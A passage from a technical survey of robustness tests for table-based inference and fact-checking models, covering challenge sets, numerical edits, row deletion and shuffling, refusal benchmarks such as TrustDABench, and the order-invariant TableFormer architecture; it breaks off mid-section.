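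Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model ignores the information in the hypothesis and relies on the structure of the sentence. The results show only that the model responded to changes in content far less often than it should have, not that structure was the reason. Changing 46 to 56 preserves both the structure of a sentence and nearly all of its words, and either could explain why the model kept its old answer. A model that compared 56 minutes with 46:06 but handled numbers poorly would fail in the same way.

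The edits reduced the models' accuracy more on sentences from the training set. The hypothesis-only model got 96.39 percent of the original training sentences right, but only 70.23 percent after label-preserving edits and 19.23 percent after label-flipping ones, so it had evidently memorised many of the sentences. The full model fell from 99.44 percent to 92.98 and 53.92 percent, respectively. Access to the table kept the drop small when the label stayed the same, but the model still got almost half of the sentences with flipped labels wrong.

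### Six challenge sets

One way to test the structure explanation is to change a sentence's structure while keeping its meaning. Shankarampeta and colleagues included such edits in a collection of challenge sets, which they built in 2022 mainly to evaluate a new training method. They edited hypotheses from alpha-1 and the development set, using software tools and some manual work. The table gives the results for an ordinary RoBERTa-large model given only the eight table rows most similar to each hypothesis. The model scored 76.56 percent on unedited alpha-1 hypotheses.

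| Set | Example of an edit | Effect on the verdict | Examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "in the last half of 1979" becomes "in the second part of 1979" | none | 1,800 | 70.56 |
| Location | California becomes Florida | entailed becomes contradicted | 1,229 | 67.60 |
| Character | "rock albums" becomes "roke albums" | none | 1,800 | 63.05 |
| Number | 29 March becomes 1 March | entailed becomes contradicted | 837 | 56.10 |
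| Negation | "are pop and rock" becomes "are not pop and rock" | entailed becomes contradicted | 1,726 | 53.70 |
| Name | Peter Henderson becomes John Doe | everything becomes neutral | 1,646 | 32.70 |

Paraphrasing lowered the model's score by only six points. In the human check of these sets, 11 of 100 sampled paraphrases had the wrong label, which could account for the whole drop. If the model depended mainly on sentence structure, the drop should have been larger. The paraphrases may have kept other clues, such as telltale words, so the model could still be relying on other artefacts.

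Misspellings are better evidence of fragility, because the model lost more than 13 points even though only one of the 100 labels checked was wrong. RoBERTa breaks rare words into fragments, so a misspelling that a person barely notices can change the model's input considerably.

The negation result is harder to interpret. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will be right about a true sentence that has become false, but wrong about a neutral sentence that has stayed neutral. It will also be wrong about a false sentence that negation has made true, if such sentences are labelled as entailed. Shankarampeta and colleagues give a rule for entailed and neutral sentences but none for contradicted ones. The score also depended on how much of the table the model was given, falling from 48.90 percent with the whole table to 46.46 percent with only four rows.

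Other scores in the collection vary even more. On a set that combines new numbers with paraphrasing, the model scored 27.46 percent with eight rows, 52.56 percent with four and 56.98 percent with the whole table. Nothing in the task explains why the model should do so much worse with eight rows than with four or the whole table, so the 27.46 percent score is probably unreliable.

### Verdicts missing from the sets

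A more basic problem is that the edits in three of the six sets remove one or more verdicts entirely. A name change makes every example neutral, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "neutral". Number and location changes turn entailed hypotheses into contradicted ones and create no new entailed ones, so a model does better on those sets if it stops answering "entailed".

How much better depends on the mix of verdicts. In alpha-1 and the development set the three are almost equally common. If that also holds for the sentences that contain a name, a number or a place, constant answers would score as follows:

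| Set | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral | Best constant answer | RoBERTa-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character, paraphrase | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | any, 33% | 63.05, 70.56 |
| Number | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | "contradicted", 67% | 56.10 |
| Location | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | "contradicted", 67% | 67.60 |
| Name | 0 | 0 | all | "neutral", 100% | 32.70 |

RoBERTa-large did about as well on the location set as a program that always answers "contradicted", and worse than that program on the number set. A model that ignored the edits, and got 76 percent of each verdict right on the original sentences, would still get about 76 percent of the contradicted and neutral hypotheses in the number set right. These make up two thirds of the set, so they would give it a total of 51 percent. It would gain a few more points from entailed hypotheses that it had wrongly called contradicted before the edits. RoBERTa-large's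 56.10 percent is close to this, so few of the new numbers may have affected its answers. Its 67.60 percent on the location set suggests that more of the changed places affected its answers, or that it tended to answer "contradicted" when a sentence mentioned a place.

A model unaffected by the name changes would still answer "neutral" about a third of the time and score about 33 percent, nearly the same as RoBERTa-large. But a model that detected the new names and treated them as contradictions, as Gupta and colleagues do, would score even lower.

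Changing names and numbers together makes this worse. "Peter Henderson's album was recorded in 1979" becomes "John Doe's album was recorded in 731", with the label neutral. A reader who takes the sentence to be about the album in the table would call it false, since the band recorded that album in 1978. RoBERTa-large scored 15.72 percent on the set with both changes, well below the 33.33 percent expected from random guessing. The model probably labeled many of these sentences "contradicted", which would be reasonable when the date given is as implausible as 731.

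A later experiment suggests that models do learn to exploit the missing verdicts. In 2023 Gupta and colleagues reused revised versions of five of the sets, leaving out the names set, and found that GPT-3.5 also did worse on edited sentences than on the originals. When they trained RoBERTa-large further on 500 number edits, its accuracy rose from 70.20 to 83.00 percent on the location set but fell from 72.72 to 62.06 percent on alpha-1. Learning to compare numbers shouldn't help much with places, whereas learning to avoid answering "entailed" would help with both. It would also limit the model to about 67 percent on alpha-1, where a third of the hypotheses are entailed.

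A tester can guard against this by reporting accuracy separately for each verdict, or by scoring each edited hypothesis together with its original. With paired scoring, a model that never answers "entailed" fails every pair in which the original was entailed.

### Numerical edits to real-world claims

For newer models, the closest evidence on edited numbers comes from *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), which uses claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims from fact-checking sources. *NumPert* adapts its edits from research on tables by Akhtar and others (2023), but QuanTemp's evidence is ordinary text, often long, so the results do not cover tables or flattening. Verdicts are either true or false, with no neutral option.

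They began with 260 true and 604 false claims and removed the fact-checkers' summaries, which would have given the answers away. Then they changed the numbers in the claims in six ways:

- **Words:** "12" becomes "twelve". In the false version, the number first rises by 10 percent.
- **Approximation:** "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars", or "about 1200 dollars" to make the claim false.
- **Range:** "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent", or "between 30 and 40 percent" to make it false.
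- **Random replacement:** another number with the same count of digits takes its place.
- **Negative number:** "4%" becomes "-4%".
- **Masking:** a row of # symbols hides the number.

The last three edits always produce a claim that counts as false. In October 2026, Aarnes and Setty repeated the edits with newer models on a slightly different selection of claims (*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*). The table shows accuracy, in percent, on claims that were originally true. All four models received instructions but no examples. The first three columns come from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 one.

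| Edit | Correct verdict | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | 87.32 | 82.69 | 76.15 | 78.12 |
| Words, same value | true | 86.38 | 79.81 | 77.00 | 81.43 |
| Accurate approximation | true | 71.76 | 60.69 | 75.29 | 77.04 |
| Accurate range | true | 70.21 | 43.92 | 73.40 | 82.39 |
| Words, new value | false | 68.54 | 83.57 | 86.38 | 86.06 |
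| Wrong approximation | false | 87.65 | 95.29 | 93.53 | 92.70 |
| Wrong range | false | 82.45 | 93.09 | 92.02 | 93.44 |
| Random replacement | false | 91.08 | 96.71 | 89.20 | 90.14 |
| Negative number | false | 62.75 | 54.90 | 33.33 | 39.22 |
| Masking | false | 10.80 | 25.82 | 19.72 | 17.00 |

Here too, a model can score well on one row by favouring one verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 93 percent of the claims with a wrong range, but it also rejected 56 percent of those with an accurate range. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 93 percent of the wrong ranges too, but only 18 percent of the accurate ones, so it was much better at telling them apart.

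When an edit replaced one value with another, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro detected the change about nine times in ten. They did somewhat worse with numbers written as words, possibly because that edit changes the value by only 10 percent. One model explanation that Aarnes and Setty examined described the difference between $330,000 in the claim and $300,000 in the evidence as a minor discrepancy. Whether such a claim is false depends on how much precision a reader expects.

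The very low scores come from masking and negative numbers, and the correct labels are debatable for both edits. A claim with its number hidden is incomplete, so on a task with three verdicts the natural answer would often be neutral. Aarnes and Setty found that models tended to treat the masking symbols as a placeholder and fill in the number from the evidence. The models also often read a minus sign as a typing error, as a human reader might. The 2025 test had only 51 true claims with negative numbers, so each one counts for about two percentage points.

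The masking and negative-number edits have a large effect on the averages. Aarnes and Setty report that GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 73.96 percent across all six edits that made true claims false. Without those two edits, its average is about 90 percent, which is a better guide to how often the model detects that a claim and its evidence give different numbers.

Their most striking result came from ordinary training of a much smaller model, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, on unedited claims. Training raised its accuracy on the original true claims from 86.35 to 95.83 percent, but lowered its average accuracy on the edits that made them false from 62.80 to 8.65 percent. The trained model also recognised 96.75 percent of the original false claims, so it would have looked like an excellent fact-checker on a standard test.

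Yet the trained model accepted nearly all the true claims even after their numbers had changed. Its training data contained no such edited claims, and adding them largely solved the problem. Without them, the model could do well by learning what true and false claims in the collection usually look like, and had little need to check the numbers against the evidence.

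## Removing, adding and editing rows

Editing the table tests a model's use of evidence more directly than rewording the hypothesis, because the hypothesis keeps all the clues in its wording. If the Length row is deleted from the album table, H1 still sounds like a true statement about a 46-minute pop album, and a model can detect that it is no longer supported only by using the table.

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues deleted rows, inserted rows and rewrote parts of rows in InfoTabS tables, and recorded how RoBERTa-large's predictions changed. In the first tests, a program edited the tables without information about which rows were relevant. Later tests used rows that crowdworkers had marked as relevant.

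### Edits to arbitrary rows

The table below gives the rates of invalid transitions, in percent, averaged over the three test sets. The columns group the cases by the model's verdict before the edit.

| Edit | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a row | 6.01 | 3.31 | 4.53 |
| Insert a row with a new key | 3.44 | 6.55 | 0 |
| Replace one value in a row | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
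| Delete a row, then insert another | 4.57 | 8.13 | 0 |

The low error rates after row deletion are not evidence of robustness, because most deletions remove an irrelevant row, and the test accepts an unchanged prediction even when the deleted row was relevant. If the model initially predicted entailment, the test counts an error only when the prediction changes to contradiction.

The errors that the test does record are clear ones. Deleting a row can't make a true statement false, yet 6 percent of entailed predictions changed to contradicted. It also can't settle a question that the full table left open, but 4.53 percent of neutral predictions changed to entailed or contradicted.

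Inserting a row should not change an entailed or contradicted verdict. A neutral verdict may change to either of the others, so the neutral error rate is zero by definition. Insertion changed contradicted predictions about twice as often as entailed ones, the reverse of the pattern for deletion. The model's predictions may depend partly on how many of the hypothesis's words appear in the table, so that adding text makes entailment more likely and removing text makes it less likely. The averages can't confirm this because they don't show which verdict replaced "contradicted".

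The combined edit is harder to interpret because the rules for the single edits would together permit every change of verdict. The published rates must therefore be based on a stricter rule.

For the update test, the program replaced one value in a row that lists several with a value from the same key in another table. The correct label depends on which value it replaced. If "country" replaces "pop" in the Genre row, H1 is contradicted, but if it replaces "soft rock", H1 is still entailed. Of the five values the program could replace in the album table (three genres and two producers), only "pop" affects H1.

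Gupta and colleagues count it in the model's favour that its predictions mostly stayed the same after these updates. The low rates are weak support for that judgement, because their rules forbid only a change from contradicted to entailed. (Under those rules the other two rates should be exactly zero, so the 0.14 and 0.11 percent must include something the written rules allow.) Predictions rarely changed in either direction, permitted or not. Some updates must have made a true hypothesis false, and a model that used the new value would then have changed its prediction. Gupta and colleagues themselves suggest that the model may not detect such a small edit.

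### Value edits with a known effect

To tell stability from insensitivity, a tester needs to know whether an edit should change the verdict. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimEval*, collected claims from published papers in medicine, machine learning and language processing. Experts then edited the tables behind the claims so that an entailed claim became contradicted. The claim keeps its exact wording, so a model that ignores the table gets no pair right, while guessing gets 25 percent. The models saw the tables as images, and their pair accuracies on the test set, in percent, were:

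| Edit | Pairs | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change cell values | 126 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 68.3 |
| Swap the names of rows or columns | 111 | 46.8 | 49.5 | 65.8 |
| Add or remove rows or columns | 14 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 50.0 |

The last row has too few pairs to compare with the others. Across all the table edits, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, judged about 82 percent of single tables correctly. If its errors on the two versions of a table were unrelated, it would get about 68 percent of pairs right. It got 65.6 percent, which gives little sign that it tended to keep its first verdict after a table was edited. Its errors look more like ordinary misjudgements.

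*FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar comparison for older systems in table question answering. Annotators cut each table down to the cells that a calculation needs, then changed one or two values to make two versions, one that changed the answer and one that did not. In the paper's example, the answer is Olsson, who received the fewest votes, with 4, while Leslie received 15. Raising Olsson's total to 361 changes the answer to Leslie, but raising Leslie's to 1,500 leaves the answer the same.

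They then counted how often a system's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after an edit. The figures below are percentages of questions from WikiTableQuestions.

| System | Edit changes the answer | Edit leaves the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 30.00 | 5.65 |
| OmniTab | 26.46 | 4.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.20 | 8.78 |
| Binder | 14.56 | 7.96 |
| TAPAS | 16.39 | 3.81 |

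This gap could come from systems repeating their old answer or from mistakes in the new calculation. Binder and TAPAS had the lowest rates in the first column, probably because both calculate from the values in the table. Binder uses GPT-3.5 to write a query and runs it on the table, and TAPAS selects cells and an operation to apply to them.

### Deleting the evidence

Gupta and colleagues then ran a much stricter test. They deleted rows that the crowdworkers had marked as relevant, after which only a neutral verdict is acceptable. The invalid-transition rates for RoBERTa-large, in percent, show how much the random test had missed:

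| Row deleted | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any row | 6.01 | 3.31 | 4.53 |
| Irrelevant row | 6.07 | 5.98 | 4.15 |
| Relevant row | 75.80 | 78.64 | 7.66 |

In more than three quarters of cases, the model still answered "entailed" or "contradicted" after the evidence was removed. It usually kept its original verdict but sometimes switched to the opposite one. The share of these two answers was similar across the three test sets, ranging from 74.70 to 81.10 percent.

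The evidence had some influence. Deleting a relevant row changed about 24 percent of entailed predictions and 21 percent of contradicted ones to neutral, while deleting an irrelevant row changed only about 6 percent of either kind to another verdict. But a model that based its verdicts on the table would have changed nearly all of them when a relevant row was deleted and none when an irrelevant row was.

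### Human and model evidence compared

The same deletions roughly showed which rows the model used. Gupta and colleagues treated a row as used if deleting it changed the prediction, and compared these rows with the ones annotators had marked as relevant. They did this for 4,600 pairs labelled entailed or contradicted, after leaving out about 200 pairs for which the annotators had not agreed on any relevant row.

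Precision was 41.0 percent, meaning that people had marked about two in five of the rows the model used. Recall was 40.9 percent, so the model used about two in five of the rows people had marked. The next table groups the pairs by which rows the model used. Its final column can be calculated from the other two.

| Rows used | Share of all pairs (%) | Correct, as share of all pairs (%) | Accuracy within the group (%) |
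|---|---|---|---|
| All the relevant rows | 27 | 21 | 78 |
| Some of the relevant rows | 21 | 12 | 57 |
| Wrong rows or none | 52 | 37 | 71 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The model was right on 70 percent of pairs, but on only 21 percent of all pairs was it both right and using all the relevant evidence. It was also right on 71 percent of the pairs where it apparently used none of that evidence. A correct verdict was therefore a poor sign that the model had found the right rows.

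In 46 percent of all pairs, no deletion changed the prediction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model ignored the table in these cases, but deleting one row at a time can't establish that. For example, the hypothesis that *Breakfast in America* was recorded before 1980 follows from the Recorded row and also from the Released row, because a band can't release an album before recording it. A perfect model would make the same prediction after losing either row, so this method would count it as using neither. The same problem arises when a hypothesis contains two errors, such as calling the record a jazz album of 56 minutes, because either the genre or the length is enough to contradict it.

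The method can also overrate a model because it counts any change of prediction, including a wrong one from entailed to contradicted. Reordering the rows alone changes some of RoBERTa-large's predictions, so a deletion may change a prediction by moving the remaining text rather than by removing a fact. However, the method doesn't count a deletion that lowers the model's confidence without changing its prediction.

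Leftover evidence is unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts. A true claim that combines two facts loses its support when either fact is deleted, whereas a false claim stays false as long as the table still refutes one part. If leftover evidence were the main cause, contradicted predictions should have stayed the same after deletion much more often than entailed ones, but the rates differ by only three points. The hypothesis-only results also suggest another cause, since a model with no table could score 60 percent on alpha-1. The general conclusion is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 46 percent.

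Deleting combinations of rows would give a more reliable figure. The album table has only 127 possible sets of rows to delete, so a tester could try them all.

### Repeated deletion in text-based fact-checking

Deleting evidence once can leave other evidence that supports the same verdict. A newer experiment on ordinary text reduces this problem by deleting repeatedly. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences behind it, then removed those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. If a model found a second supporting sentence, they removed that one in the next round.

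Deng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model gave the original correct verdict. Those for the later rounds are calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

| Version of the model | All evidence | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83 | 47 | 27 |
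| After ordinary fine-tuning | 96 | 86 | 86 |

Fine-tuning on claims with complete evidence made the model more accurate but far less likely to change its verdict when that evidence was removed. If the model cited the wrong sentences, removing them would leave the real evidence in place, and the model could be right to keep its verdict. But the fine-tuned model found 85 percent of the annotated evidence on FEVER, so wrong citations can explain only part of the result.

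The training data are a more likely cause. Deng and colleagues left out neutral claims, so the fine-tuning data had no examples in which "not enough information" was correct. RoBERTa-large was trained on neutral examples from InfoTabS, but those hypotheses often had distinctive wording. This training did little to teach it that a hypothesis worded like a typical entailed one could be neutral because a row was missing.

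Deng and colleagues also point out that FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to decide a claim, but not every sentence that could decide it. Crowdworkers marking table rows may have done the same. If so, a test that deletes only the marked rows would count it as an error when the model uses the remaining evidence.

### Missing cells in table question answering

Zhou and colleagues removed relevant cells from the tables for questions that require calculation or comparison. In a separate test, they replaced the whole table with a single cell containing "None". The scores are the percentage of answers on WikiTableQuestions that exactly matched the original answer.

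| System | Original table | Relevant cells removed | No table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52.26 | 9.57 | 8.84 |
| OmniTab | 58.12 | 12.55 | 7.76 |
| TAPAS | 47.02 | 8.21 | 2.80 |
| Binder | 45.67 | 11.62 | 6.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.06 | 16.52 | 6.95 |
| LLaMA2 | 35.92 | 11.91 | 7.44 |

These systems lost most of their correct answers when the evidence was removed. GPT-3.5 kept the largest share, about two in five. Some of the remaining correct answers may be legitimate, because a language model chose the relevant cells in this dataset and may have missed some.

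The contrast with RoBERTa-large is smaller than it looks, because a model without evidence can guess the right verdict far more easily than the right name or number. A low score also doesn't mean that a system declined to answer, since a system that invented a different number would score the same on this test as one that reported that the cells were missing.

On TAT, a set of questions about financial tables, TAPEX answered only 9.65 percent correctly with the full table and 5.38 percent without the relevant cells. Zhou and colleagues found that "2019" was the answer to every question that TAPEX and OmniTab still got right without those cells. The two systems had apparently learned that this year was a common answer. Inference models can take a similar shortcut when the wording of a hypothesis is enough to predict the verdict.

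*TableSeek* (2026) repeats the no-table test on a newer question-answering benchmark, TCR-Bench, and reports scores close to zero. It reports no such result for TabFact, on the grounds that most statements make little sense without their table. One of its TabFact prompts tells the model to answer "false" both when the table contradicts a statement and when the table can't verify it. With that prompt, a deletion test can't distinguish a verdict of "neutral" from one of "contradiction".

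### TrustDABench

TrustDABench, which Shi and colleagues published in August 2026, includes the missing test of whether a model says that it cannot answer. Its questions are about data files, and the models can write and run code to answer them. It has 2,340 examples altered with 19 kinds of edit. In 1,205 of them, the edit makes the question unanswerable, and the model should decline or ask for clarification. In the other 1,135, the edit is harmless, and the model should still give the original answer.

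Seven kinds of edit make a question unanswerable. Five remove something necessary, such as a column, a set of values or a whole file. The other two create a conflict. One adds a second, incompatible value for the same fact, and the other gives two different columns the same header. A language model grades the responses, giving full credit for a refusal with the right reason and half credit for a response that mentions the problem but answers anyway.

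The table shows each model's refusal score and the share of its originally correct answers that became wrong after harmless edits. Both are percentages, averaged over the two datasets the questions came from.

| Model | Refusal score (higher is better) | Answers broken by harmless edits (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21 | 13.23 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92 | 11.67 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 13.58 | 9.10 |
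| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16 | 13.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10 | 10.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50 | 36.99 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.98 | 12.04 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04 | 16.79 |

Even GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal on about two thirds of the unanswerable questions. This resembles RoBERTa-large's failure to answer "neutral", but neutral is one of three listed verdicts in inference, whereas a model in TrustDABench is asked for a number and has to raise the problem unprompted. Shi and colleagues found that prompts warning of such edits raised the refusal scores, although they remained low. The scores also don't penalise excessive caution, since a model that declined every question would get 100 percent.

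The models detected missing data much more easily than conflicts. Across all eight models, the refusal score was 16.49 percent for deletions and 0.46 percent for conflicts, and no model exceeded 1.54 percent on conflicts. GPT-5.5 must therefore have scored about 34 percent on deletions alone.

In these individual failures, models answered despite missing or conflicting data. When Shi and colleagues deleted a column of total performance scores, a Gemini model averaged four other scores and reported the result as the total. Asked to count the people who appeared in two lists, Qwen3.6 27B found that one of the files was missing and answered zero. In another case, a ledger of range hoods gained a second row for the same hood model and barcodes, with a quantity of 25 instead of 43. The correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row was right, but Claude-Sonnet-5 counted both rows and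 reported 1,176.

GPT-5.5 came closer to catching a conflict. It found two columns headed "Total Score" and calculated that they differed in 399 rows. The software that loaded the file had added a suffix to the second column's name to distinguish them. GPT-5.5 took the lack of a suffix to mean that the first column was the right one, and reported that 58.48 percent of staff were high performers. The other column would have given 69.79 percent.

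Of the harmless edits, the most damaging for every model was adding rows clearly marked as something other than real observations, such as summaries or samples. A model that includes these rows in a calculation gets the wrong result. For seven of the eight models, the next most damaging edit was splitting the data across sheets of a workbook or merging the sheets into one.

This difference helps explain why GPT-5.5 leads on refusals and Claude-Sonnet-5 on stability. GPT-5.5 more often reported that a column or file was missing, but that doesn't help when all the data is present and the model has to exclude the right rows or join the right sheets. A model that always calculates an answer can do well on harmless edits and badly on unanswerable questions. A more cautious model may lose points on harmless edits, where refusing an answerable question counts as an error. The published scores don't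 show whether this happened to GPT-5.5.

The lead on stability is also less certain than the lead on refusals. Each model's stability score covers only the questions that model first answered correctly, so the scores cover different questions. GLM-5.2 was slightly more stable than Claude-Sonnet-5 on one of the two datasets.

Research on general questions also suggests that answering well and declining well are separate abilities. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were not consistently better at declining unanswerable questions. More accurate models declined more reliably on maths problems with missing information, but less reliably on questions about events after their training data ended.

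## Reordering rows and columns

Reordering the rows of the album table leaves its facts unchanged, so a robust model should still judge that the table entails H1, the claim about a 46-minute pop album. The same applies to reordering the columns of a larger table, as long as each header moves with its cells. Reordering is one of the easiest perturbations to label because the tester doesn't need to know which rows are relevant.

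### When order matters

Some hypotheses do depend on row order. Shuffling the rows of the election table from TabFact can make "The first district in the table re-elected its incumbent" false. Such cases are rare in question answering. Dong and colleagues searched three datasets for words like "first", "last" and "top" and checked the matches by hand. They removed 3.0 percent of WikiTableQuestions, 0.6 percent of FeTaQA (which has longer, free-form answers), and nothing from TAT (the questions about financial tables).

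Position words seem to be more common in TabFact. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) excluded claims with such words from part of its analysis, leaving 1,755 of 2,000. The 12 percent excluded may overstate how many claims depend on the table's layout, since a claim that a team "finished last" contains a position word but doesn't.

Order can also carry meaning even when the hypothesis doesn't refer to it. In some tables a blank cell means "same as above", and in company accounts a line such as "Revenue" often introduces the rows beneath it. Shuffling the rows of such a table destroys information, so a model that changes its answer afterwards may be right to do so.

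### How order affects a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through an operation called attention. For each token *i*, the model computes a score with every token *j*, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × vⱼ

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are vectors that the model computes from each token, and *d* is the dimension of *q* and *k*. Neither formula depends on a token's position, and reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change it. Attention alone would therefore treat "Spain beat Ukraine" and "Ukraine beat Spain" as the same collection of words.

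Designers solve this by adding position information. BERT and RoBERTa add a vector for each token's place in the sequence. Many newer models instead rotate *q* and *k* by an angle that depends on the position, so the score reflects the distance between two tokens. Most current chat models also let a token attend only to tokens before it, so they process the top row of a table without information from the rows below.

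These signals are necessary for sentences, but in a flattened table they also encode the arbitrary order of the rows. If the Length row moves to the top of the album table, the tokens of "46:06" get new positions, and their scores with other tokens change. Training may teach a model to compensate, but it can also teach it to rely on row order.

In *TABLEFORMER*, Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give an example with TAPAS, the BERT-based model for tables. The table lists two songs, "Screwed Up" at 5:02 and "Ghetto Queen" at 5:00. When asked for the longest length, TAPAS answered 5:00. When they moved the first row to the end, it correctly answered 5:02. They suggest that its training data had biased TAPAS toward values near the end of a table.

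### Row shuffling on InfoTabS

Gupta and colleagues shuffled the rows of InfoTabS tables in 2021 and counted how often RoBERTa-large changed its verdict. Every change is an invalid transition. The rates, in percent, are grouped by the model's verdict before the shuffle:

| Test set | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-1 | 9.25 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| alpha-2 | 12.2 | 8.76 | 6.8 |
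| alpha-3 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Average | 12.02 | 11.36 | 8.79 |

Deleting an irrelevant row changed 4 to 6 percent of verdicts, and shuffling changed about twice as many. This makes sense if position is the cause, because a deletion shifts only the rows below it, while a shuffle moves nearly every row.

The comparison with deleting relevant rows is more worrying. Deleting a row that the hypothesis needs changed only 24 percent of entailed predictions to neutral. Shuffling changed half as many, even though it removes no evidence.

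The rates were highest on alpha-3, whose topics were absent from the training data. The model was also less accurate there, so it probably had more borderline predictions that a small disturbance could change. Gupta and colleagues don't report the accuracy after shuffling. It may have barely changed, since some of the changed predictions must have corrected mistakes.

### TableFormer

Yang and colleagues designed TableFormer so that reordering can't affect its output. They started from TAPAS, which adds up six vectors for each token. These represent:

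- the token itself
- its position in the whole sequence
- whether it belongs to the sentence or the table
- its column number
- its row number
- the rank of its value among the numbers in its column

TableFormer drops the row and column numbers and replaces each token's position in the whole sequence with its position inside the cell. These positions still distinguish "Los Angeles" from "Angeles Los", but they don't show which cell came first. The rank can stay because it depends on the cells' values, not their order.

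Without further changes, the model would also lose track of which cells belong together. When Yang and colleagues took the same position signals away from TAPAS, its accuracy on SQA, a collection of linked questions about Wikipedia tables, fell from 57.6 to 29.1 percent. TableFormer therefore adds a number *b* to each attention score, chosen by the relation between the two tokens:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(relation of i and j)

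There are 13 relations:

| Tokens | Relations |
|---|---|
| Two tokens in the table | same cell, same row, same column |
| A cell and its header | cell to header, header to cell |
| Two header tokens | same header, different headers |
| Table and sentence | cell to sentence, header to sentence, sentence to cell, sentence to header |
| Two tokens in the sentence | sentence to sentence |
| Any other pair | other |

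In the song table, "5:02" and "Screwed Up" are in the same row, "5:02" and "5:00" are in the same column, and "5:02" and "Ghetto Queen" fall under "other". The model learns a separate set of 13 numbers for each attention head, one of several copies of the attention operation in each layer. The base model has 1,872 of these numbers, far fewer than the roughly 786,000 parameters that TableFormer saves by dropping the row and column vectors.

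The order therefore can't affect the verdict. If someone swaps the two songs, each token still enters the model with the same vector, because none of the remaining signals depends on the row's place. Each pair of tokens also has the same relation, since "5:02" is still in the row of "Screwed Up". The scores and weighted averages are then the same, so the next layer receives the same vectors. The same reasoning applies to every layer up to the last, where the model computes its verdict. This holds only if the whole table fits into the input. If software cuts off a long table, the order determines which rows remain.

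On TabFact, Yang and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of every test table. The accuracies, in percent, are medians of five training runs:

| Version | TAPAS, original | TAPAS, shuffled | TableFormer, original | TableFormer, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 72.3 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Large | 74.5 | 73.7 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Base, extra pre-training | 77.9 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Large, extra pre-training | 80.6 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

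TAPAS lost only 0.8 to 1.4 points when rows and columns were shuffled. The base TableFormer was already 2.7 points ahead on the original tables, so most of its lead after shuffling came from representing the table better, and only about a point came from being unaffected by reordering. On SQA, where a system has to select the right cells, TAPAS lost 3.7 to 6.5 points after shuffling.

### Shuffled training data

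A simpler remedy is to shuffle the training tables without changing the model. Yang and colleagues tested this with TAPAS-base on SQA, so the results concern question answering. They made between 1 and 16 shuffled copies of each table. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after a shuffle. All figures are percentages.

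| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shuffled | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 61.1 | 57.4 | 14.0 |
| with 1 shuffled copy | 63.4 | 63.4 | 9.9 |
| with 4 shuffled copies | 65.1 | 65.0 | 8.1 |
| with 16 shuffled copies | 62.4 | 62.2 | 7.0 |
| TableFormer | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.1 |

A single shuffled copy removed the accuracy drop, but the model's answers still switched between right and wrong on nearly one question in ten. More copies made the answers slightly more consistent, but accuracy fell again with 16 copies.

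TableFormer takes about 20 percent longer to train, and it can't answer a question about the top row. Yang and colleagues found four such questions among 1,800 in SQA, but they checked only 125 that TAPAS had answered correctly and TableFormer had not, so there may be more.

The same principle appears in newer models that predict a missing value from a table's other columns, which is a different task from inference. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the model Mitra encodes no positions and is invariant to the order of rows and columns, apart from rounding errors. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are invariant only to the order of rows, because they mark each column with its own identity.

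General-purpose language models can't easily drop their position signals, which they need for prose. One compromise is to connect a separate table encoder to the language model. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with such an encoder gave consistent answers when tables were shuffled more often than models that received only text.

### Verdicts of newer models

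In the most recent study of inference itself, from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 2,000 TabFact claims. Three were ordinary language models, and four were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

Some models can give a different verdict when they receive the same request twice, so Zhang and colleagues also measured this. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of verdicts that changed, and the last three show accuracy in percent.

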